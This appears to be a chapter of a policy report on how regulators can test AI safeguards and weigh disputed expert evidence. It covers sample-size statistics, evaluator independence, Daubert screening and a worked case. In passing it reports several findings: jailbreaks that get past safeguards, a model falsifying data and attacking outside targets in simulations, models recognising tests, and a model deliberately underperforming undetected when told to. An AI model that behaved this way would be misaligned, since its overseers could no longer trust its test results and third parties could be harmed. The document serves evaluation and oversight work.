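The rules should identify the exact product, because a model's name is not enough. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of an OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. An early variant without the separate biological filters refused 2.1 percent of a set of dangerous biology requests, while variants with all the safeguards included in the customer version refused all of them.

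The protocol should therefore list the version, a hash of its weights, each filter and its settings, and the standing instructions the company adds to every conversation. It should also specify the type of account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account may soon be measuring how the model treats flagged users. Volkswagen's diesel cars were much cleaner in the laboratory than on the road, and an AI company could similarly give the evaluator a better-protected version than the public gets. To check for this, the evaluator should send some requests through ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognise.

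Both sides should supply test requests. The insider may know where the safeguards are weak, and the company knows more about how people misuse its model. In the worked case, suppose the company, the insider and an outside evaluator each write 200 requests, with 70 expert attacks and 130 easier requests in each set. An insider who wants to stay anonymous can send requests through the regulator. The evaluator's requests remain secret until the test is over. If the model does much better on the company's requests than on the secret ones, the company may have prepared the model for the requests it wrote.

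AI companies already hold back test material for this reason. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, half the requests came from an attacking program whose output the company had not used in training. Any retest needs new requests too. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test. The repair was quick and useful, but the repeated test alone could not show how well it worked on other dangerous requests.

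The scoring rule needs written examples, because some answers are neither refusals nor plain help. SecureBio found that the early variant sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless, then gave help that might still transfer to the dangerous version. The company would probably count such an answer as a success for the safeguards, while the insider would probably count it as a failure, so they should agree on how to score these answers before either knows how many there are. They should also decide whether an attempt means one message or a whole conversation, and how many attempts each attacker gets.

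Two graders should then mark each answer separately, without knowing who wrote the request, and a third should settle disagreements. Small grading errors matter when failures are rare. If graders wrongly marked 1 percent of safe answers as failures, a perfect model would appear to fail about 6 times in 600. Automated graders need particular care. When OpenAI staff read the apparent misses in one of the company's monitoring tests, they found that most came from mismatches between the monitor and the grader, not from the model hiding its reasoning. An expert should therefore read every answer marked as a failure and a random sample of the rest.

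The evaluator must also fix the number of requests in advance, since someone free to stop at any time could do so after an unusually good or bad streak. The evaluator should publish the counts and settings for every run, including any it abandoned and why, but keep successful attacks confidential. Even honest testers make mistakes that only the settings reveal. OpenAI, for example, corrected its scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

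If the two sides cannot agree on a rule, the regulator should choose one and record their objections before testing begins. An objection a party raises only after losing deserves less weight, unless the party could not have known about the problem earlier.

### The owner's part of an official sample

American food and drug law gives companies a way to check the government's tests. *Examination and investigation samples*, in the eCFR, requires officials who take a food, drug or cosmetic for analysis to collect at least twice as much as they expect to need. Once the Food and Drug Administration has finished its analysis and reserved enough for a possible trial, the owner can ask in writing for part of what remains. A company that thinks the government's laboratory made a mistake can then have another laboratory analyse the same batch.

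The rule has exceptions, such as when the double quantity would cost more than $150, the product cannot be preserved for a meaningful second analysis, or the product is imported. In draft guidance, FDA (2022) notes that the requirement does not cover medical devices or tobacco products, and that its practice is to collect a separate portion for the owner whenever reasonable.

AI evaluators could adopt the same principle more easily, because a copied model does not spoil. The company already has the model but lacks the evaluator's secret requests, so the evaluator should write twice as many requests as the test needs, sort them into closely matched pairs, and randomly choose one from each pair to use. After the test, the company would receive the requests used and the model's answers, and could challenge individual scores. If it still disputed the result, a different evaluator could run the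 unused requests on the same frozen version of the model.

The food rule gives this right to the owner and to anyone named on the label, but not to a customer who complained about the product. A rule for AI should be more generous to the insider, who may be the only person outside the company who can spot a wrong setting. The insider could read the results under supervision, with the details of successful attacks removed if necessary.

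### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a model gets through *n* independent attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still fits the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean attempts therefore give an upper bound of about 1 percent. The exact minimum for a 1 percent bound is 299.

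A pass mark of no failures in 299 attempts is easy to understand but harsh. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit in the worked case, would fail the test about four times in five. The evaluator can allow a few failures at the same level of confidence by making more attempts.

| Failures allowed | Attempts needed to show a rate below 1 percent | Chance that a model with a 0.5 percent rate passes | Chance that a model with a 0.2 percent rate passes |
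|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22 percent | 55 percent |
| 1 | 473 | 32 percent | 76 percent |
| 3 | 773 | 46 percent | 93 percent |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57 percent | 98 percent |

The invented company's own test, with 5 failures in 1,000 attempts, was 49 attempts too short to meet this standard. The table also shows that a company whose true failure rate is just below its limit will struggle to prove that with a test of ordinary size. It can run a much larger test or build safeguards that fail less often.

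The pass mark depends on who has the burden of proof. With 600 attempts, a company that had to show a failure rate below 1 percent would succeed only with 0 or 1 failures. A regulator that had to show a rate above 1 percent would need at least 11. A result from 2 to 10 would prove neither claim, so the side with the burden would lose on this evidence. Both sides should know these thresholds before the test starts.

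All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help to predict the result of another. Near-copies of a request break this assumption. If a model refuses a request, it will probably refuse it again with three words changed, so 299 versions of one request may be little better than a single attempt. Statisticians estimate how much information such a sample contains with the formula

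effective number of attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of versions of each idea and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the evaluator in the worked case had taken 60 ideas and written ten versions of each. If *r* were 0.5, the 600 requests would be worth only about 109. A clean result would then give an upper bound of 2.7 percent, not 0.5 percent.

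The GPT-6 Astra card reports a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task where it could falsify data. The model did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and the model falsified nothing. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the falsification rate for that task with those instructions, but repeating the task more times would not give a bound for other tasks.

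### What 18 failures in 600 would show

In the worked case, the invented company's released model fails 18 of the 600 requests, or 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.8 to 4.7 percent. If the true rate for this mix of requests were 1 percent, 18 or more failures would occur in only about one in 20,000 tests, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The failures are very unevenly distributed.

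| Type of request | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 210 | 17 | 8.1 percent |
| Easier | 390 | 1 | 0.3 percent |

If the company's promise covers each type of serious misuse separately, the released model does not meet it, because the interval for expert requests runs from about 5 to 13 percent, far above the limit.

If the promise is about the average of all serious attempts in real use, the answer again depends on how common expert attacks are. They made up 35 percent of the test because the evaluator wanted enough of them to measure well how often the safeguards fail against them. With the same weighting as for the company's own test, an expert share of 5 percent gives an overall failure rate of about 0.65 percent, and the company has probably kept its promise. The overall rate passes 1 percent when the expert share reaches about 9.5 percent. But the failure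 rate for expert attacks is uncertain, and if it were 5 percent, their share would have to reach about 16 percent. The regulator should therefore get the usage records and the company's interpretation of its promise before the test. Otherwise the company can choose whichever mix of attacks and interpretation suit the result.

With every safeguard on, the released model fails expert requests about as often as the insider said the tested model did. This weakens the company's explanations that retraining fixed the weakness, or that the 8 percent appeared only because the testers had switched off the filters. But the new expert requests might be harder than the old ones. If anyone kept the original 500 requests, the evaluator should run those on the released model too. A high failure rate would be strong evidence that the weakness remained, while a low one would be weaker evidence of a general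 repair, because the company could have trained the model on those requests. The test with new requests cannot show whether the company ran the earlier internal test, why it left the result out of the system card, or which version that test used.

### Why passing proves less than failing

A genuine failure shows that safeguards can be broken, but safeguards that pass have only stopped the attacks the evaluator tried. Real attackers may be more skilled or keep trying for longer. The best evidence on how much persistence matters comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which by December 2025 had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But its experts needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

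Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. An evaluator with only a few hours might therefore pass a model whose safeguards would fail under longer testing. Because the times differ so much between types of request, a company could also greatly improve its result by including more of the types its safeguards block best.

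These findings are a year old, and developers have strengthened their safeguards since. They still suggest that requiring safeguards to stop every expert would be a poor standard, because every system AISI had tested would have failed it. A regulator can instead set a maximum failure rate for a fixed number of attempts, or a minimum amount of expert time that the safeguards must withstand. The second standard suits a safeguard meant to delay attackers until monitors catch them.

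Products also change after a test, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI adjusted the point at which its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined, according to the company's system card, as reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models are not reliably harder to break. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A regulator could apply this by naming the version that passed and requiring a new test if the company retrains the model, loosens a filter or gives the model new tools.

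Some test failures prove less than they seem to. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where the model appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet use, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. A small change to the instructions, ruling out internet use more explicitly, cut that to 2 of 500. AISI noted that the model often considered whether the exercise was a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI did not dismiss the result, because models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

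### Models that recognise a test

Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it. The problem has since become more serious. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at its highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 showed awareness in 27.7 percent of samples at the same high setting. Because of these rates, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

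According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects that future models in the series will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. He also thinks that similar scores from one version to the next mean that safety is falling behind, because the tests become more misleading while the challenge grows. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently, although a regulator cannot assume that this is the case.

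A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of its tests, behaves perfectly in all of those, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − *q*) × real failure rate

If *q* were 0.5, the invented company's 0.5 percent would correspond to a real rate of 1 percent, the limit it promised. This is an extreme case, and Apollo's figures come from tests of deception and sabotage, not from requests like those in the worked case. Recognition also matters less for a simple filter that blocks certain content however the main model reasons.

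The obvious precaution is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of its coding agent and had GPT-6 Astra carry out the next step of each in a simulation. When another model had to pick the real record over the simulated one, it chose wrongly 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks. That is much lower than Apollo's 41 to 51 percent, although the tasks were quite different. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a similar simulation whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

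An evaluator can also separate runs in which a model mentions a test from the rest. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 53 percent less often in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent. Stated recognition of a test therefore does not seem to explain the improvement.

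But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. GPT-6 Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning contains. When researchers gave it instructions such as avoiding certain words in its reasoning, it complied in 60.9 percent of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told it to do badly in tests on purpose, it could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch this. Because OpenAI had asked for the behaviour, these results don't show that the model tends to do this unprompted, but they are still a good reason to distrust a safety case that depends on a model failing a test of dangerous skills.

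A regulator should therefore ask for the test results with and without the runs in which the model recognised a test, and compare both with monitoring records from real use. If the model misbehaves noticeably more often in real use than in tests, the monitoring records deserve more weight.

### Who chooses, pays and equips the evaluator

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose their financial ties, standardising their contracts so that companies cannot shop around, and imposing a waiting period on staff who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

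A experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and other economists in 2013, suggests that such changes can make a large difference. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Pollution is easier to measure twice than the safety of an AI model, but the incentives are much the same.

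An AI regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, let the company and the insider each strike out a few names, and pick at random from the rest. It could pay those it picks from a levy on large developers, at a rate that does not depend on the result. Companies would still bear the cost, but no single company would decide who gets the money. If the list were short, conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid, because the people best able to test a model have often worked for its developer or hope to.

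Government institutes do not need the companies' fees, and AISI has more relevant experience than most private evaluators. But AISI also works in partnership with companies. In May 2026 it announced an agreement with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing. Its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of weaknesses, and it works with developers to fix what it finds. This work benefits the public, but an institute that has helped a company repair a safeguard should not be the only judge of whether that safeguard is now good enough. A regulator could use different staff to help with repairs and to judge the results, or have a private evaluator repeat part of the test.

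The evaluator needs access to the released model with its filters on and off, access to the model's reasoning, and enough capacity to run hundreds of requests quickly. Limited access can undermine a comparison. For example, Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Evaluators also need the company's technical advice, because an outsider may fail to elicit an unfamiliar model's full capabilities and wrongly conclude that it is harmless. SecureBio sensibly accepted OpenAI's suggestions on this but kept control of its own methods. Evaluators need legal protection as well, since attempting to misuse a model normally violates the company's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith testers who follow established practices.

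Independent testing doesn't have to take long. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported the missing refusals on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. It already had its tests and experts in place. A regulator that begins recruiting after an insider complains would be much slower, so regulators should sign contracts with several evaluators in advance.

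### Questions a test cannot answer

A test measures what a model does now. It cannot establish what executives knew at an earlier date, whether a manager ordered staff to leave out a result, or whether a safeguard that works today already worked at launch. If the company still has the launch version, the evaluator can test it, but must also restore the filters and settings used at the time. The regulator needs records and witnesses to answer the other questions.

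Tests are also a poor guide to very rare disasters. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, the monitor never gave GPT-6 Astra the highest severity rating, which is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. Even if the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the rate at about 1 in 18,000. A company running a million such tasks a week could have about 55 of these events a week without contradicting the result. To show a rate below one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million clean attempts, each resembling the circumstances in which a disaster might happen. Nobody knows those circumstances well enough to list them. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together over days, which no set of separate requests could have reproduced.

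Evaluators can test the parts of such a disaster separately. They can measure whether the model has the necessary skills, whether the sandbox holds, and how often the monitor raises an alert. Multiplying the failure rates of the sandbox and the monitor gives the risk that both fail only if the failures are independent. If each fails once in 1,000 attempts, the result is one in a million, but the true risk could be close to one in 1,000 if a model that defeats one safeguard can usually defeat the other. How closely the two failures are linked is mostly a matter of engineering judgment, and competent engineers may disagree.

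## Hearing experts who disagree

In the worked case, both sides can accept that the released model failed 18 of 600 requests and still draw opposite conclusions. An expert for the invented company may say that few real attackers are so skilled, while an expert for the insider calls the safeguards plainly inadequate. The official choosing between them may not know enough about machine learning to fully follow either argument. American courts have long had this problem. Regulators can take good questions from the courts' rules for screening experts, but those rules do not determine which expert is right.

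### How American courts screen experts

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts judged expert evidence mainly by whether the expert's field generally accepted the method. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Since then, federal trial judges have had to check that expert evidence is relevant and reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

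In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*, Justice Breyer (1999) applied the same approach to engineers. A minivan's tyre had blown out, killing a passenger, and the plaintiffs' expert blamed a defect. The tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. The expert held that misuse leaves at least two of four physical signs, but he found slight traces of all four and explained each one away. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony, and said that experts must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work. An AI tester could make a similar mistake by deciding, one harmful answer at a time, that none would have helped an attacker.

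Under the current federal rule, the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the evidence will help, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of them. The 2023 amendment added "more likely than not" because many judges had been leaving juries to weigh the weak foundations of expert evidence.

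The amendment also aimed to curb exaggeration. Capra (2024), the rules committee's long-serving reporter, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that experts have an incentive to sound certain because a qualified opinion impresses a jury less. He drafted a ban on overstatement, but the Justice Department opposed it, and committee members feared endless arguments over words such as "definitely". The final text instead requires judges to check that the opinion does not go beyond what the method supports.

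Courts let most experts testify. According to the official notes to the rule, rejection is "the exception rather than the rule", and a party has to show only that its expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. Two experts who contradict each other can therefore both testify.

### Applying the Daubert factors to a safeguard

Suppose the company's expert says that the released model stops at least 99 percent of serious misuse attempts. This claim is testable if the expert specifies the model version, the safeguards and what counts as an attempt, whereas a claim that the safeguards are "robust" is too vague to test. The insider's expert can also make an untestable claim, for instance by treating every good result as proof that the model recognised the test.

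Few company safety tests go through peer review, and by the time a journal published one, the company would probably have replaced the model. Breyer accepted that a claim may lack peer review only because no scientist had ever been interested in the question. For AI safety tests, a reasonable substitute for peer review is a review by an outside evaluator who has read the transcripts and can publish criticism without the company's consent.

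The error rate of an expert's method is how often it leads to the wrong conclusion, for example by passing a safeguard that attackers then break easily. It is easily confused with the failure rate of the safeguard itself. An expert may know that failure rate precisely without knowing how often such tests mislead. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, jailbroke systems that their developers had presumably tested.

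Very few binding standards govern how testers attack a model, so regulators have to rely on a protocol that both sides signed beforehand. AI researchers widely accept red-teaming as a good way to find weaknesses but not as proof that none remain, so the acceptance factor helps the insider's expert more than the company's.

The notes to Rule 702 list other useful checks, such as whether the expert did the research before the dispute and considered obvious alternative explanations. In the worked case, an expert who blames the 40 failures on poor refusal training would need to rule out that the testers had switched off the filters.

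### Stuart Russell's evidence against OpenAI

Federal judges have already applied these rules to AI safety. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its pursuit of profit and wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. In March 2026, *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted three of his four opinions: that AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to control it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway.

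The judge excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. At an earlier hearing, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk to humankind at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, with no scientific basis. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had only cited industry leaders' estimates and did not adopt them as his own. That decided the issue, because an expert may not simply pass on other people's unsupported figures. The ruling does not mean that catastrophic risk is too speculative for any expert to discuss. An expert who derived a probability from test data and showed the steps would be in a stronger position.

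Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, but the judge admitted his evidence because it was relevant to Musk's theory of the case. Such general evidence would be much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a particular safeguard works.

The same order barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had independently investigated Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal. OpenAI could not have used the investigation to strengthen its case without a long argument about how the firm conducted it. A regulator could similarly give little weight to a company's favourable outside safety review unless the reviewer comes to answer questions.

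The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in state court, where a different test applies. The California Supreme Court (2012) set it out in *Sargon*, which upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a dental implant company's expert. The company had about half of 1 percent of the world market, but the expert testified that it would have become an industry leader if a university had not broken a contract. The damages could have exceeded a billion dollars. California judges may reject an expert's opinion if it relies on material no reasonable expert would use, if that material does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. They may not reject an opinion just because they find a competing expert more persuasive. Screening may matter less in the OpenAI case, because a judge will probably decide it without a jury and will have to read the disputed reports anyway.

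### How many judges understood the factors

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, interviewed a representative sample of 400 state judges by telephone. Most said they found the *Daubert* factors useful, but far fewer showed that they understood the two most statistical factors when asked how they would apply them.

| Factor | Judges who clearly understood it |
|---|---|
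| General acceptance | 82 percent |
| Peer review | 71 percent |
| Whether anyone can test the claim | 6 percent |
| Error rate | 4 percent |

A dispute over a model's failure rate depends mainly on the last two. The survey may be too harsh. It is 25 years old, and a judge who struggles to define a concept on the telephone might use it well after reading both sides' arguments. But a later survey described by CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre, found that judges on average still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lawyers or lay people did. Judges with more training also reported excluding more evidence, perhaps because training made them stricter or because stricter judges sought more of it.

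*Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that judges overestimate their own abilities, and that some decline to appoint neutral experts because they do not realise they need them. Regulators could easily make the same mistake. An agency should have a statistician read the expert reports before the hearing and write a plain-language explanation of what each error rate measures.

### Why agencies can hear more

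Federal agencies generally do not have to follow Rule 702 in their own hearings. *Use of Federal Rules of Evidence in Federal Agency Adjudications* (1986), from ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found hundreds of sets of evidence rules. Some admit almost anything, others tell the hearing officer to follow the federal rules "so far as practicable", and the rest treat those rules as guidance. Screening out weak reports is less useful in an agency hearing because there is no jury to protect and the official has to read a report to decide whether to exclude it. Agencies also have to act early, and a strict screen might leave an AI regulator with no admissible evidence about a model that is two weeks old.

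Agencies still benefit from asking the *Daubert* questions. An expert who has to state an error rate cannot rely on reputation alone, and a decision that explains why one method was better than another is more likely to survive review. In a 2004 immigration case, a federal appeals court said that the "spirit of *Daubert*" applies to agencies even though the rule does not. In *Regulatory Daubert*, Raul and Dwyer (2003) propose that courts use *Daubert*'s principles when they review the science behind agency decisions.

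A company's lawyers could attack ten imperfect tests one at a time and have all ten excluded, even if together they made a strong case. Wang (2026), in *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings*, doubts that *Daubert* is useful in agency hearings and proposes simpler rules, partly for people who appear without a lawyer. AI companies will have lawyers, but Wang's doubt is still reasonable because the official who screens the evidence also decides the case. An AI regulator should therefore use the *Daubert* factors to decide how much weight an opinion deserves, and exclude only what is plainly irrelevant or worthless.

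A company's expert may also rely on data that nobody else can see. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert in a disability case refused to hand over her private job surveys because they contained clients' confidential information. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically make her evidence inadequate. An AI regulator should give an opinion based on hidden data much less weight if the company won't let the other side's expert read the data even in confidence.

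### Procedures for settling the disagreement

| Procedure | How it works | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed experts | A judge picks neutral specialists, whom both sides can question | The breast implant panel gave a clear answer | It took two years |
| Advisory committee | Outside specialists discuss the evidence and often vote | Drug regulators use them routinely | The agency can ignore the vote |
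| Board of inquiry | A small panel holds a hearing and writes a decision | The aspartame board explained its reasons, but the commissioner overruled it | Slow, and not final |
| Science court | Scientists cross-examine each other before scientist judges | Never adopted by the US government | Facts and values are hard to separate |
| Experts questioned together | Opposing experts testify side by side and question each other | Common in Australia | A confident speaker can dominate |

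In 1996 Sam Pointer, the federal judge coordinating thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the claim that implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show this, and the Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion the next year. This was too late for Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. An AI model would have changed many times in two years, so such a panel is better suited to recurring questions, such as how to count repeated attempts, than to a dispute over one release.

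Advisory committees are quicker, but their advice isn't binding. In November 2020 none of the 11 voting members of a Food and Drug Administration committee accepted the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The agency approved the drug seven months later, and three committee members resigned. Similarly, the European Commission's scientific panel on AI can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk but cannot make the Office act.

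The Food and Drug Administration approved the sweetener aspartame in 1974, then suspended the approval after objections and doubts about the manufacturer's studies. In 1980 a board of three scientists rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage, but thought that the rat studies did not rule out brain tumours. The law required reasonable certainty of no harm, so the board advised against approval pending further research. Commissioner Arthur Hull Hayes overruled it in 1981. He interpreted the tumour data differently, also cited a newer Japanese study, and concluded that aspartame met the legal standard. The board and Hayes both gave written reasons, so outsiders could see exactly where they disagreed. An AI regulator that overrules its experts should also publish both sets of reasons.

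In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer, proposed what became known as the science court. Advocates with scientific training would argue each side and cross-examine each other, and the judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the answer. They would rule only on facts and leave policy to elected officials. In the 1970s Minnesota tried to arrange one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the parties could not agree on terms. Many of the farmers who opposed the line objected to more than its possible effects on health, and a ruling on the science would not have resolved their other objections.

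Australian courts and tribunals often have opposing experts meet before the hearing, without lawyers, and write down where they agree and disagree. The experts then give evidence together. The judge leads the discussion, and the experts can question each other, so someone who understands the subject can challenge an evasive answer immediately. A shy expert may do badly, and two experts from the same small field may be too polite to challenge each other. A regulator can reduce both problems by having each expert answer every question in writing before they meet. For an urgent AI dispute, joint expert evidence is probably the best of the five procedures, because it takes only a few days and needs only the experts the parties have already chosen.

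### Whether "adequate" is a technical question

The science court depended on separating facts from policy. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, argued in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that regulatory science does not allow a clean separation. She examined how American environmental and drug regulators used their advisers, and concluded that science produced for a regulator differs from ordinary research because officials need an answer by a deadline, the data are incomplete, and experts have to make assumptions that the evidence does not settle. Calling a question "scientific" also gives scientists authority over it, so people fight over the label. In her view, successful advisory bodies negotiate where science ends and policy begins.

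Her argument fits AI safeguards well. In the worked case, someone has to decide whether half an answer counts as a failure, how many tries an attacker gets, and whether to average expert attacks with easier ones. Any of these seemingly technical choices could turn a pass into a fail. Calling the safeguards "adequate" also requires a judgment about how much harm the public should accept in return for the model's benefits, and machine-learning experts have no special right to make that judgment.

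The best reply to Jasanoff predates her book. In 1983 a National Research Council committee recommended that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, though it did not want separate organisations for the two jobs. The committee recognised that assessment involves policy choices, and advised agencies to write those choices down as general guidelines before individual cases arose. This approach accepts much of Jasanoff's argument but keeps the distinction useful. If experts have to list their assumptions, a company cannot present a lenient scoring rule as a purely technical matter, nor can an official present a political decision as a scientist's finding. A regulator should therefore ask each expert to list separately the findings that would stand whatever the reader's view of AI and the choices that a reasonable person could make differently.

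### Experts with ties to one side

Most people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a company that makes them, hold its shares, or depend on it for access. Many other experts work for groups that campaign for stricter rules, or depend on grants from donors who are worried about AI. Some have both kinds of tie. The judge counted Russell's role in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as part of his expertise, but an opponent could cite the same role as evidence that he is committed to one view. Both readings would be reasonable, because people often gain their expertise and form their convictions through the same work.

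Banning every expert with ties to AI companies would leave a regulator with only those who have no inside experience of frontier models. It is better to set restrictions according to each expert's role.

| Tie | As a neutral adviser or panel member | As a witness for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, current pay or job talks with the company | Exclude | Allow, with full disclosure |
| Paid work for a group campaigning on the dispute | Exclude | Allow, with full disclosure |
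| Past job at the company or a rival | Exclude for a fixed period, such as two years | Allow, with dates and remaining obligations |
| Published opinions on AI risk | Allow, and balance the panel | Allow |

Existing rules partly address experts' conflicts of interest. In federal civil cases, paid experts must normally disclose their fee, their publications from the past ten years and the cases in which they testified in the past four. They do not automatically have to disclose shares or job offers. Criminal law generally bars temporary federal advisers from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. The EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests.

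Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help much on its own. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with advice from others who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A hearing offers better protection than the experiment did, because an opposing expert can challenge the advice itself. Disclosure can also be late or incomplete. In the breast implant litigation, the plaintiffs learned that one of the four neutral scientists had dealt with a manufacturer while serving. The judge found no bias and kept the report, but the dispute gave the losing side a reason to distrust it.

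Regulators can find more neutral people outside AI, as Kantrowitz suggested. A medical statistician can judge whether 600 requests support a claimed failure rate, and a security engineer from a bank can judge a sandbox. But they may not know how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model, so they should question the parties' AI experts rather than replace them. If the regulator's own staff disagree, it should put their dissent on file, as the US nuclear regulator's procedure allows.

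### A joint statement for the worked case

Before the hearing, the regulator should send both experts the same questions and have them meet without lawyers or managers. Australia's code for expert witnesses forbids witnesses to follow any instruction to avoid agreement, and an AI regulator should adopt the same rule. After meeting, the experts should sign a statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and what observation would change each expert's mind.

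In the worked case, the invented experts might agree on these points:

- With every safeguard on, the released model failed 17 of 210 expert requests and 1 of 390 easier ones.
- The overall 3 percent does not estimate the failure rate in real use.
- If the company's promise covers the average of all serious attempts, the model breaks it once experts make more than about 9.5 percent of them. Given the uncertainty in the test, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 16 percent.
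- The new test cannot show why the earlier one gave 40 failures in 500.

They might dispute three others:

| Disputed point | Company's expert | Insider's expert | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many serious attempts come from experts | About 4 percent | About 15 percent | A random sample of real attempts. A share above 16 percent would persuade the company's expert, and one below 6 percent the insider's |
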